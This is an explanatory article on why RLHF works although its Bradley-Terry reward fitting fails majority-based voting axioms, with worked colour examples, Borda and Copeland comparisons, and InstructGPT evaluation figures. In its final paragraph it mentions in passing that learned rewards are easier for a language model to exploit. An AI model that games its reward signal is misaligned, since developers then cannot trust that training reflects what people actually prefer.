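# Why RLHF Works in Practice Although It Fails Majority-Based Voting Axioms

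## How does RLHF turn many people's judgements into one model, and what do voting axioms require?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model with a reward learned from people's comparisons of its responses. People read several responses to the same prompt and mark which they prefer, a second model learns to score responses in a way that predicts those preferences, and further training pushes the language model towards high-scoring responses. This has been the standard way to turn a model that merely continues text into one that follows instructions helpfully. But people often disagree about which response is better, and a procedure that turns conflicting preferences into a single ranking is, in effect, a voting rule. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine individual preferences into collective decisions, offers axioms, or conditions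 that a good voting rule should plausibly meet. RLHF fails several of the best known. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask, "Why does RLHF perform well in practice, even though it violates these essential axioms?"

### From comparisons to a trained model

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model built on GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labellers. For the supervised stage it assembled about 13,000 prompts with human-written examples of good answers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The model that comes out of this stage is the *reference policy*. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that gives each possible response a probability.)

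The team next took another set of about 33,000 prompts, used the supervised models to generate most of the responses, and had a labeller rank between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36.

The comparisons then serve to fit a *reward model*, a function that gives each prompt and response a single score. Fitting one requires an assumption that links scores to choices. The usual choice is the *Bradley-Terry model*, on which the chance that a person prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ is the logistic function $\sigma$ of the difference in their rewards:

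$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $r$ the reward. Two responses with equal rewards split people evenly, a gap of 1 means that about 73% of choices go to the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 3 means about 95%. Only gaps matter, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which comes to minimising

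$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the response the labeller preferred, $y_l$ the one the labeller rejected, and the average runs over the whole dataset. If the reward model places the preferred response 2 points above the other, that comparison adds about 0.13 to the loss. If it places it 2 points below, the comparison adds about 2.13. Confident mistakes are therefore expensive, and where people split, the best the model can do is a moderate gap that matches the split.

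In the last stage the language model itself changes. It generates responses to prompts (about 31,000 of them for InstructGPT, with no human labels attached), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left to itself this would drag the model into territory where the reward model has seen no data and its scores mean little, so developers subtract a penalty for straying from the reference policy. The objective is

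$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

averaged over prompts. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of the trained policy $\pi$ have moved from those of the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the KL coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. A smaller $\lambda$ means stronger optimisation of the reward.

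This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, put at the centre of their own method:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The sign $\propto$ means "is proportional to", and dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all responses makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective can be rewritten as a constant minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Rafailov and colleagues inverted the formula to compute a reward from the policy, which lets developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. Their method keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption and the same objective, so in principle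 it aggregates preferences as ordinary RLHF does.

In the formula, the reward multiplies the probabilities set by the reference policy. Suppose the reward model scores one of two responses a point above the other, but the reference policy gives the higher-scoring response a probability of only 1%. The trained model produces that response about 2.7% of the time at $\lambda = 1$ and more than 99% of the time at $\lambda = 0.1$. So the trained model may not usually give the response that the reward model ranks first, but it will if optimisation is strong enough and the reference policy gives that response any probability at all. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, that when optimisation is strong, an error that looks minor in the reward can become a large one in the model's behaviour.

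### When fitting a reward amounts to a vote

None of this mentions voting, and it doesn't need to if labellers disagree only because they judge a common standard imperfectly. Suppose that 70% of the comparisons between two responses favour response A over response B. A may be better, with each labeller perceiving this imperfectly and picking A 70% of the time. Or 70% of labellers may always prefer A and 30% always prefer B, with nobody making a mistake. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the shares, so it leads to the same reward gap in both cases, log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If the labellers are noisy judges of a common standard, the gap estimates how much better A is. If they want different things, it is hard to say what the gap estimates, and it is only one possible way of settling their disagreement.

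*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for social choice theory on this distinction. Maximum likelihood, the statistical principle behind the Bradley-Terry loss, suits people trying to estimate a shared truth. When people legitimately disagree because their values differ, the paper argues, it makes more sense to ask whether the method of combining their opinions satisfies principles of fairness and consensus. Real labelling probably involves both cases. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which they considered high for such a complex task. We cannot tell from this rate alone how much of the remaining disagreement came from carelessness and how much from taste.

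In voting terms, the responses are the candidates and the labellers are the voters. A *preference profile* is the collection of all labellers' preferences over a set of responses, and an *aggregation rule* is a function that takes any profile and returns one collective ranking. Xiao and colleagues observed that reward modelling fits this description, since it takes in comparison data and produces scores that rank the responses. They also noted that when they discuss RLHF in connection with the axioms, they mostly mean this reward-modelling stage. However, the practical success in the puzzle is that of the language model produced by the final stage, which depends on a reference policy and a penalty as well as the reward scores, as the formula above shows.

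RLHF differs from an election in other ways too, which Dai and Fleisig (2024) set out in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*. An election has a fixed and usually short list of candidates, whereas a prompt has a practically unlimited number of possible responses, and labellers see only the few that were sampled. Election theorists commonly assume that every voter ranks every candidate. In RLHF, each labeller judges a small part of the material, few labellers (sometimes only one) judge each response, and the labellers may not represent the people who will use the model. An election has to fill a post, while a reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared, including responses to new prompts. For this reason, Dai and Fleisig treated a prompt and its response together as the "candidate". Halpern and colleagues added that the reward model must also generalise from the sampled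 labellers to a broader population of users.

Finally, a language model gives every possible response some probability and draws from that distribution each time someone asks, rather than picking one winner. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) therefore described the trained model in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* as a *probabilistic social choice function*, a rule that takes a preference profile and returns a lottery over the candidates. They preferred methods that aim directly at a suitable lottery, such as Nash learning from human feedback, which uses no reward score.

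Most of the mathematical work on RLHF and voting sets these complications aside. It fixes a single prompt and a finite list of responses, assumes that the share of people preferring one response to the other is known for every pair, and often lets each response's reward be set independently. These simplifications make it possible to prove results, but the idealised case may not look much like the data. In the InstructGPT procedure, for example, one labeller ranks all the sampled responses to a prompt, so labellers who disagree may never judge the same pair. Their disagreement presumably affects the reward model mainly through similar responses to other prompts.

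### Five people, three colours and four axioms

An example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues shows what the axioms require. Five people are asked whether their favourite colour is blue, red or green. Three rank blue first, red second and green third. The other two rank red first, green second and blue third. These rankings give the following pairwise comparisons.

| Comparison | In favour | Against | Share in favour |
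|---|---|---|---|
| Blue over red | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| Blue over green | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| Red over green | 5 | 0 | 100% |

*Pareto optimality* is the least demanding of the four axioms. If every person prefers one response to another, the collective ranking must put that response higher. Here all five people prefer red to green, so red must come above green. The axiom is hard to object to, since a ranking that broke it would contradict everyone's preference.

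A *majority winner* is a response that more than half of the people rank first. *Majority consistency* requires the collective ranking to put such a response at the top whenever there is one. Three people out of five rank blue first, so blue must win. The axiom has the same appeal as ordinary majority rule, because choosing something other than most people's favourite seems to need a justification.

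Often no response is the favourite of more than half the voters, particularly when there are many responses. *Condorcet consistency* covers more cases by comparing responses two at a time. A *Condorcet winner* is a response that beats every other response in a pairwise majority vote, and the axiom requires it to come first if one exists. Blue is also the Condorcet winner, since it beats each of the other two responses by 3 to 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* presents the usual argument for the axiom, which is that the Condorcet winner is stable because no challenger could defeat it in a straight majority vote. If any other response were chosen, a majority would prefer a specific alternative.

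*Pairwise majority consistency* extends the same idea from the winner to the whole ranking. If a ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the axiom requires the aggregation rule to return it. For the colours, that ranking is blue, red, green. The rationale is that if the majority's preferences already form a consistent order, there seems to be no need to overrule any of them. This is a natural requirement for a reward model, because training uses the scores of all responses, not just the best one.

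Majority consistency, Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency are together called the *majority axioms*. Anyone who ranks a response first also prefers it to each of the others, so a majority winner is always a Condorcet winner. Any rule that satisfies Condorcet consistency therefore satisfies majority consistency, but not vice versa. Where it applies, pairwise majority consistency requires more than Condorcet consistency, but it applies less often, because one response can beat all the others even when the majority's preferences among the others don't form a consistent order.

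Researchers disagree about whether these axioms should carry over from elections to language models. Maura-Rivero and colleagues thought it clear that the model in the colour example should return blue, because a majority prefers it. Dai and Fleisig were more cautious. They thought that majority consistency has no clear translation to reward modelling, where choosing a single winner is no longer the main objective, and they rewrote Condorcet consistency as a condition on scores. If one response is better than another by more than some margin *on average* across the population, its score must be higher by more than that margin. This condition is sensible, but it depends on average values rather than majorities. Suppose the three people who favour blue value blue at 1, red at 0.9 and green at 0, and the other two value red at 1, green at 0.5 and blue at 0. The average value of red is then 0.94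 and that of blue 0.6, so the rewritten axiom would favour red, although the original requires blue.

### The Borda and Copeland rules

Two voting rules matter for what follows, and both start from the pairwise comparisons in the table. The *Borda rule*, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century, gives a candidate one point from each voter for every candidate that the voter ranks below it. Among three colours, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place none. Red collects 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Dividing by the number of voters and the number of rivals turns the points into a *Borda score*, the average chance that a person drawn at random prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative:

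$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[P(y \succ y')\big]$$

This gives 0.7 for red, 0.6 for blue and 0.2 for green. In RLHF, $y'$ comes from whatever process supplied the responses for comparison, so a response's Borda score depends on which other responses labellers saw it with. The rule matters here because, under idealised conditions, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward ranks responses by their Borda scores. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) treats this result as established.

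The *Copeland rule* ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority. Blue beats two colours, red beats one and green beats none, so the Copeland ranking is blue, red, green, the same as the pairwise majority ranking. A Condorcet winner beats every rival, so it always has the highest possible Copeland score. The rule ignores the size of each victory. Blue's win over red by a single vote counts as much as red's unanimous win over green, whereas under the Borda rule the unanimous win puts red ahead of blue.

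People have argued over this difference for more than two centuries, and the debate remains unsettled, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In one of its examples, 21 voters choose among four candidates. Candidate C is the Condorcet winner, beating A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7. Candidate B loses to C by one vote but beats A by 13 to 8 and D by 21 to 0. The Borda rule therefore elects B, with 44 points to C's 38.

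### When the majority goes round in a circle

The three majority axioms constrain a voting rule only if there is a majority winner, a Condorcet winner or a consistent majority ranking, and there may be none of these.

| Place | Ana | Bob | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Red | Green | Blue |
| Second | Blue | Red | Green |
| Third | Green | Blue | Red |

Suppose Ana ranks red first, then blue, then green. Bob ranks green first, then red, then blue, and Carla ranks blue first, then green, then red. Each person's ranking is coherent, yet the majority prefers red to blue, blue to green and green to red, each time by 2 to 1. This is a *Condorcet cycle*. Whichever colour a rule selects, two of the three people prefer some other colour, so the majority axioms don't constrain the result. Pareto optimality doesn't constrain it either, because there is no pair on which all three people agree.

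A reward model cannot represent a cycle, because red would have to score higher than blue, blue higher than green, and green higher than red. In this case the Bradley-Terry fit gives all three colours the same score, and each has a Borda score of one half.

Xiao and colleagues noted that the Bradley-Terry model can fail to fit people's preferences exactly even when the majority's preferences are consistent and contain no cycle. This happens with the five people in the colour example. For blue to beat both red and green with 60% of the votes, its reward must be about 0.41 higher than each of theirs. Red and green would then have equal rewards, and the model would predict an even split between them, but all five people prefer red. No three scores can reproduce these shares, so any reward fitted to them has to be a compromise.

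## In what sense does RLHF fail the majority axioms?

In the colour example, three of the five people put blue first, but the Bradley-Terry compromise puts red first. One such profile is enough to establish a failure, because a rule satisfies an axiom only if the axiom holds on every profile. This failure comes from the loss itself, which leads to a Borda ranking. Researchers have also found failures that come from comparing some pairs more often than others, and from reward models that cannot score each response separately.

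### Why the fitted reward ranks responses by Borda score

Take the idealised case of one prompt, a finite list of responses, a free score for each of them, and unlimited data, so that we know the true share $P(y \succ z)$ for every pair. Suppose also that both responses in each comparison come independently from the same distribution $D$. The Bradley-Terry loss is then

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y,z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)\big]$$

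If a share $P$ of people choose $y$ and the rest choose $z$, the pair contributes $-P \log \sigma(d) - (1-P)\log \sigma(-d)$ to the loss, where $d = r(y) - r(z)$ is the reward gap. The derivative with respect to $d$ is $\sigma(d) - P$, the share that the reward model predicts will choose $y$ minus the actual share. Lowering $d$ therefore reduces the loss when the prediction is too high, and raising $d$ reduces it when the prediction is too low.

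With only one pair, training could close the error completely. But a response has one score and many rivals, and raising that score widens its gap to all of them at once. The derivative with respect to $r(y)$ is therefore an average of the errors over all rivals:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(y)} = D(y)\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) - P(y \succ z)\big]$$

At the minimum, which we can call $r^*$, this derivative is zero for every response. Moving the actual shares to the other side gives

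$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma\big(r^*(y) - r^*(z)\big)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\big] = B(y)$$

So the best fit predicts the right average win rate for each response, which is its Borda score. It may still be wrong about every individual pair, as long as each response's errors cancel out.

The remaining step is to show that a higher Borda score means a higher reward. Define $f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}[\sigma(t - r^*(z))]$, the average win rate that the model predicts for a response with score $t$. The logistic function is strictly increasing, so $f$ is too. Every response is compared with responses drawn from the same distribution $D$, so $B(y) = f(r^*(y))$ for every response $y$. One response therefore has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues give the proof in this form.

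The argument requires the loss to reach its minimum at finite scores, which it may not do. If nobody prefers any other response to a certain one, the loss keeps falling as that response's score rises. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) solves this by adding a small penalty on the squares of the scores. The penalty adds a multiple of $t$ to $f(t)$, which still increases, so the responses are still ranked by Borda score. The colour example doesn't need the penalty. Nobody prefers green to red, but two people prefer green to blue and three prefer blue to red, and that chain is enough to keep all the scores finite.

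The equation for average win rates is much older than language models. Zermelo (1929) introduced what is now called the Bradley-Terry model in a paper on chess tournaments, *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung*. Organisers usually rank players by games won, which works well when everyone plays everyone else equally often but not when a tournament ends early. Zermelo instead estimated the playing strengths that made the observed results most probable, whatever the schedule. *Ranking Participants in Tournaments by means of Rating Functions* credits Stob with showing in 1985 that, under quite general assumptions, methods of this kind give the same order as counting wins when each player meets every other once. Counting a response's wins against all its rivals is the Borda rule. Halpern and colleagues identified *Relationships between Borda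 voting and Zermelo ranking*, by Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009), as the closest precursor of the modern theorem. Siththaranjan and colleagues later restated the result for RLHF.

The later versions add that the theorem holds even when the Bradley-Terry model is false. If the model were true of the population, a majority would always prefer the response with the higher reward. The Borda, majority and true reward rankings would then coincide, and with unlimited data the fit would satisfy every majority axiom. So with free scores, the fit fails these axioms only where the Bradley-Terry model misdescribes how people's preferences are split. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute such misfits to *hidden context*, which is anything that affects a person's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include the labeller's identity, the criterion the labeller was applying,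 and a lapse of attention.

### Red wins although the majority prefers blue

Suppose the labellers in the colour example compare all three pairs equally often. The Borda scores, summed over the two rivals rather than averaged, are 1.4 for red, 1.2 for blue and 0.4 for green. If green's reward is set at 0, the rewards that satisfy the equation above are about 1.55 for red and 1.24 for blue. These rewards give the following predictions.

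| Comparison | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

Every prediction is wrong by nearly 18 percentage points. The reward model overstates how often red is preferred to blue and understates, by the same amount, how often red is preferred to green, so red's average is right, as are the averages for the other two colours. No other scores fit better. Scoring blue above red would correct the direction of one comparison but worsen the fit elsewhere.

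RLHF violates all three majority axioms on this one profile, since each requires blue to come first. The ranking still satisfies Pareto optimality, since red stays above green. Pareto optimality always holds with free scores and equal counts. If everyone prefers response A to response B, anyone who prefers B to a third response also prefers A to it, so A has at least as many wins as B against every other response and also wins the direct comparison.

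How much this affects the language model depends on the last stage of training. If the reference policy gives each colour the same probability, then with a KL coefficient of $\lambda = 1$ the model answers red 51% of the time, blue 38% and green 11%. At $\lambda = 0.1$ it answers red about 95% of the time and blue nearly all the rest. Halpern and colleagues note that, in general, the factors by which RLHF multiplies the reference probabilities follow the order of the Borda scores. Maura-Rivero and colleagues did not regard the KL penalty as a remedy, because it only moves the model back towards an unaligned pretrained model.

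In the same example, the presence of green causes the reversal. If red and blue were the only responses, blue would win by 3 to 2, since the Borda rule is just majority voting when there are two candidates. Green is nobody's favourite, and adding it changes nobody's preference between red and blue. But red beats green unanimously, while blue beats it only 3 to 2, and this difference puts red ahead. Maura-Rivero and colleagues used this to show that RLHF also violates *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the condition that the collective choice between two options should depend only on how people rank those two.

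For three responses the condition is easy to write down. Call the share who prefer one response minus the share who prefer the other the *margin*. If blue beats both rivals, red still overtakes it whenever

$$m(\text{red},\text{green}) \;>\; m(\text{blue},\text{green}) + 2\,m(\text{blue},\text{red})$$

In the example, the left side is 100 points and the right side is 20 + 40 = 60. If only four of the five people had preferred red to green, the two sides would have been equal, and blue and red would have tied.

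A Condorcet winner can lose first place but can never come last. It takes more than half the votes against each rival, so its average Borda score exceeds 0.5, which is the average across all responses. If a share $q$ of people rank a response first, it wins at least $q$ of the vote in every comparison, and it is guaranteed first place among $m$ responses when $q$ exceeds $(m-1)/m$. With three responses the threshold is two-thirds, which blue's 60% does not reach. With ten it is 90%, so over a long list the guarantee covers only a response that nearly everyone puts first.

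A majority could also get its way by lying. Siththaranjan and colleagues drew on earlier results in social choice theory to argue that labellers may have an incentive to misreport their preferences. Suppose two of the three people who favour blue falsely say that they prefer green to red. Red's victory over green shrinks from 5–0 to 3–2 and its summed Borda score falls from 1.4 to 1.0, so blue wins with 1.2. Labellers would need to know roughly how the others will answer, and in a large labelling project they may well not. Still, it is odd that the rule gives three people out of five their favourite only if two of them misstate a preference about the other two colours.

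### When labellers compare some pairs more often than others

The Borda result assumes that every response is compared with the same mix of rivals. If labellers see one pair far more often than the rest, the function $f$ differs from response to response, and the reward ranking need not follow the Borda scores. Zermelo dealt with the same imbalance in unfinished tournaments, which an RLHF dataset may resemble more than it does a complete tournament.

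Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020) studied this more general case in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*. They had in mind systems that pool many people's judgements to make social decisions. In one such project, online workers compared pairs of kidney patients, and a single Bradley-Terry model turned their answers into priorities. Their setting allows any number of comparisons for each pair and gives each alternative its own free score.

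Their counterexample has nearly the same structure as the colour example. Alternative A beats B by 3 to 2 and C by 3 to 2, while B beats C by 10 to 1. The majority ranking is A, B, C. The Bradley-Terry fit gives A a score of 0, B about 0.32 and C about −1.26, so B comes first. They traced how this happens by increasing only the number of times B beats C. B's score rises with each additional win, equals A's when the count is 4 to 1, and exceeds it after that.

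Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the same failure occurs in any model where the chance of preferring one alternative to another is a strictly increasing, differentiable and strictly log-concave function (one whose logarithm curves downwards) of the difference between their scores. This class includes the logistic function and the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which assumes normally distributed noise. The proof starts from a dataset where A splits evenly with both B and C, and B beats C by 100 to 1. By symmetry, A's score must lie halfway between the other two, so B scores above A. Tipping both even splits very slightly in A's favour moves the scores only slightly, so B stays on top even though majorities now prefer A to both B and C.

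How much unequal counts contribute is less clear. Ge and colleagues describe these results as strongly dependent on varying the number of comparisons across pairs. That is true of the setting, but the 10-to-1 example would fail even with equal counts. If labellers compared all three pairs equally often and divided in the same proportions, B's summed Borda score would be 1.31 and A's 1.2. To isolate the effect of unequal counts, suppose that 75% rather than 100% of people prefer red to green, with blue still beating each of them by 3 to 2. With equal counts, blue beats red by 1.2 to 1.15. If labellers compare red with green twenty times as often as either other pair, the fitted scores are about 1.07 for red, 0.97 for blue and 0 for green. Red now wins, although nobody's preferences have changed, because the loss contains so many comparisons of red and green that fitting their gap accurately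 matters more than placing blue correctly.

The same paper also proves that, with free scores, maximum-likelihood fitting satisfies two other axioms. The first is a version of Pareto optimality, in which one alternative must not score below another if it wins their direct comparison and has both more wins and fewer losses against every third alternative. The second is *monotonicity*, which means that adding a comparison that A won can only raise A's score relative to all the others. Noothigattu and colleagues regarded these two properties as central and thought majority consistency was arguably less universally desirable. They didn't see their counterexamples as pathological, since in them a strong preference on one pair overrides a weak majority on another.

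### When responses cannot have separate scores

A real reward model is a neural network that computes every score from the same parameters. This lets it score responses that nobody has compared, but it also means that training cannot adjust one response's score without affecting others. Ge and colleagues showed that this coupling can break even Pareto optimality, which every standard voting rule satisfies, as does the Bradley-Terry fit when each score can be set independently.

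They modelled the reward as a weighted sum of fixed features. Each response $y$ has a list of numbers $\phi(y)$, and its reward is

$$r_\theta(y) = \theta_1 \phi_1(y) + \theta_2 \phi_2(y) + \dots$$

Training chooses only the weights $\theta$. This corresponds to removing the last layer of a pretrained language model, using its internal representation of the text as the features, and fitting one new layer on top. The weights minimise a total loss of the form

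$$\sum_{y \neq z} n_{y \succ z}\;\ell\big(r_\theta(z) - r_\theta(y)\big)$$

where $n_{y \succ z}$ is the number of people who prefer $y$ to $z$, and $\ell$ sets the penalty for a given reward gap in the wrong direction. The Bradley-Terry loss is the case $\ell(t) = \log(1 + e^t)$.

The theorem applies to any loss $\ell$ that meets two conditions. First, $\ell$ must be lower at some gap than at a gap of zero. This rules out losses that are minimised by giving every response the same score. Second, $\ell$ must either be strictly convex, or be convex and never decrease as the gap in the wrong direction grows. The logistic, exponential and hinge losses all qualify. For any such loss, there are features and a preference profile for which the fitted reward violates both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency.

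The construction uses six responses with two features each. Three of them, $a$, $b$ and $c$, are well separated, and each has a neighbour at a small distance set by $\varepsilon$. The positive number $\delta$ determines the direction from $c$ to its neighbour $c'$.

| Response | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 2 | 1 |
| $a'$ | $2 - \varepsilon$ | 1 |
| $b$ | 1 | 1 |
| $b'$ | $1 - \varepsilon$ | 1 |
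| $c$ | 0 | 0 |
| $c'$ | $-\varepsilon$ | $\delta\varepsilon$ |

A majority of people, say 60%, have the ranking $a, a', b, b', c', c$. The other 40% have the ranking $c', c, b', b, a', a$. The two groups disagree about every pair except $c'$ and $c$, where everyone prefers $c'$.

From the table, the reward of $c'$ minus that of $c$ is $\varepsilon(\delta\theta_2 - \theta_1)$. To respect the unanimous preference for $c'$ over $c$, $\theta_2$ must be larger than $\theta_1/\delta$. But the weights depend almost entirely on the comparisons between distant responses. People split 60 to 40 on every pair among $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the best Bradley-Terry scores are evenly spaced at about 0.54, 0.27 and 0. Only $\theta_1 \approx 0.27$ and $\theta_2 = 0$ produce these scores. With these weights, the reward of $c'$ is lower than that of $c$ by about $0.27\varepsilon$, although everyone prefers $c'$.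 If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the close pairs shift the weights too little to reverse this.

The unanimous preference for $c'$ over $c$ has little effect on the fit because the two are so close together in the features that no reasonable weights could move the predicted preference far from 50%. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 2$, the reward model predicts that about 49.9% of people prefer $c'$ to $c$, when in fact everyone does. Raising $\theta_2$ enough to correct the order would increase the scores of $a$ and $b$ relative to $c$ by at least about 0.13. Distorting those well-fitted comparisons would increase the loss by more than correcting the order would reduce it.

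The failure comes from trying to fit one set of weights to people who disagree. Ge and colleagues assumed that the learner sees everyone's complete ranking, with each pair counted equally often, so poor data is not the cause. A linear reward can also represent each person's ranking and the majority's. (Weights of 1 and $2/\delta$ produce the majority's ranking. Equal weights do so only if $\delta$ is greater than 1, a condition that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes in its own simulation of the example.)

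This example supports only limited conclusions. It breaks pairwise majority consistency but not majority consistency, since the majority winner, $a$, still comes first. The misplaced pair is at the bottom of the ranking, and its two rewards are nearly equal. The simulation compared the Bradley-Terry fit with a rule that Ge and colleagues designed to satisfy the axioms, and measured the value of the top-ranked response to the worse-off group. With more data, that value converged under both methods to −2, the value of $a$ to the minority, so following the axioms made no difference to the minority here. But the axioms are about order, and a small distance in features need not mean a small difference to people. Two answers that differ in one digit could have very similar features, even though every reader prefers the correct one.

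The failure may also depend on the features being fixed. Developers often train the whole network, so the features can change to separate $c$ from $c'$. Halpern and colleagues therefore treat the linear model as a convenient special case, but they report that *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* extends the failure to richer classes of reward model. In both cases, they argue, the failure occurs because a restricted model has to fit all comparisons with shared parameters, and a pair on which everyone agrees may have little influence on those parameters.

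### What the failures assume

The results differ in their assumptions, and it matters which of them a given criticism of RLHF relies on.

| Result | Scores | Comparisons per pair | Majority axioms that fail | Pareto optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda equivalence, with the colour example | Free | Equal | All three | Holds |
| Noothigattu and colleagues | Free | Any number, including unequal | Pairwise majority consistency | Holds, in a version for counts |
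| Ge and colleagues | Linear in fixed features | Equal | Pairwise majority consistency | Fails |

The table lists only what each work proves or what its example shows, so an example may also fail in ways not listed. In the 10-to-1 dataset, for instance, A is also a Condorcet winner that fails to come first. The first row is enough to show that RLHF can overrule a majority. Showing that it can overrule everybody also requires assuming restricted rewards, and a reward model flexible enough to score the responses independently would fix that failure. It would not fix the colour example, where the scores were already unrestricted.

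These results prove only that some profile, and in the last case some arrangement of features, leads to a violation. They don't show whether such profiles are common, because a rule violates an axiom even if it fails on only one profile in a billion.

Noothigattu and colleagues made one estimate of how often the Bradley-Terry fit departs from the majority ranking. They considered three alternatives for which the majority has a consistent ranking, and drew the share of people on the majority's side of each pair uniformly between 50% and 100%. The fit departed from the majority ranking in 16.6% of cases. The Borda theorem explains this number. With equal counts, the condition on margins given above holds with a probability of exactly one in twelve, and in those cases the Condorcet winner loses first place. In another twelfth of cases, the fit keeps the Condorcet winner first but swaps the other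 two, which brings the total to one in six.

So in this exercise a Condorcet winner comes first about 92% of the time. However, the uniform draw is a mathematical convenience. It makes a near-even split and near-unanimity equally likely, and it lets the three pairs vary independently, although if most people prefer blue to red and red to green, blue would probably do rather well against green. It also excludes Condorcet cycles by design. For a failure like the one in the colour example, the second-best response has to beat the third by a much larger margin than the best response does, and only data on people's judgements of real responses can show how often that happens.

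## How well does RLHF work, and would the usual tests notice a failed axiom?

The main evidence that RLHF works also consists of people's judgements of real responses, but researchers collected it to find out whether people prefer the trained model's answers to those of another model, usually one without RLHF. The majority axioms instead concern whether the top-ranked response would win a majority vote against every alternative. A model can therefore win nearly all its comparisons with a weak rival and still give an answer when most people would prefer a different one.

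### What InstructGPT showed

Ouyang and colleagues evaluated InstructGPT mainly by asking labellers to compare its answers with those of other models. The labellers came from the same contractor team that supplied the training comparisons, and the prompts came from customers whose data was kept out of training. For each model, the researchers calculated a *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which labellers preferred its output to that of a fixed baseline. They chose the largest supervised model, with 175 billion parameters, as the baseline because it performed near the middle of the range.

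InstructGPT won 73.4% of its comparisons with this baseline, which had already learned to imitate human-written answers, so this figure comes closest to isolating what the later stages added. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 received a prompt designed to make it follow instructions. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The reinforcement-learning run for the largest model took less than 2% as much computation as pretraining GPT-3.

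The labellers who judged InstructGPT had also produced its training data, so their preference for it might not have been shared by other people. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired a second group of labellers who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. The team also split its training labellers into five groups and fitted reward models to four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the group left out 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the labellers they had learned from. So InstructGPT had not simply learned the quirks of particular contractors. However, the training labellers and the second group came through the same vendors, and the team called for more work on broader groups of users and on prompts where people disagree about the desired behaviour, which are the prompts where the majority axioms matter.

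Some of the gains don't depend on preference votes. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. When a task required it to stick to a supplied text, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when asked to be respectful, but it did not improve significantly on tests of bias. Its scores also fell on some public language benchmarks, and mixing pretraining text back into training reduced these losses but did not eliminate them. These measures apply standards that nearly everyone shares, so they provide good evidence of improvement but little evidence of how RLHF settles disagreements.

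### Preference training in 2025 and 2026

A recent model's overall quality is weaker evidence for RLHF than InstructGPT's win rates were, because developers now combine several kinds of reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as one part of *post-training*, which covers everything after the initial training on web text. Lambert expects people to see RLHF as what led developers to invest in other uses of reinforcement learning, such as training reasoning models.

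For many tasks, a program can now supply the reward by checking whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code passes its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, advises making a task checkable wherever possible, partly because learned rewards are easier for a language model to exploit. Learned rewards remain useful for open-ended helpfulness, which a program mostly cannot check.

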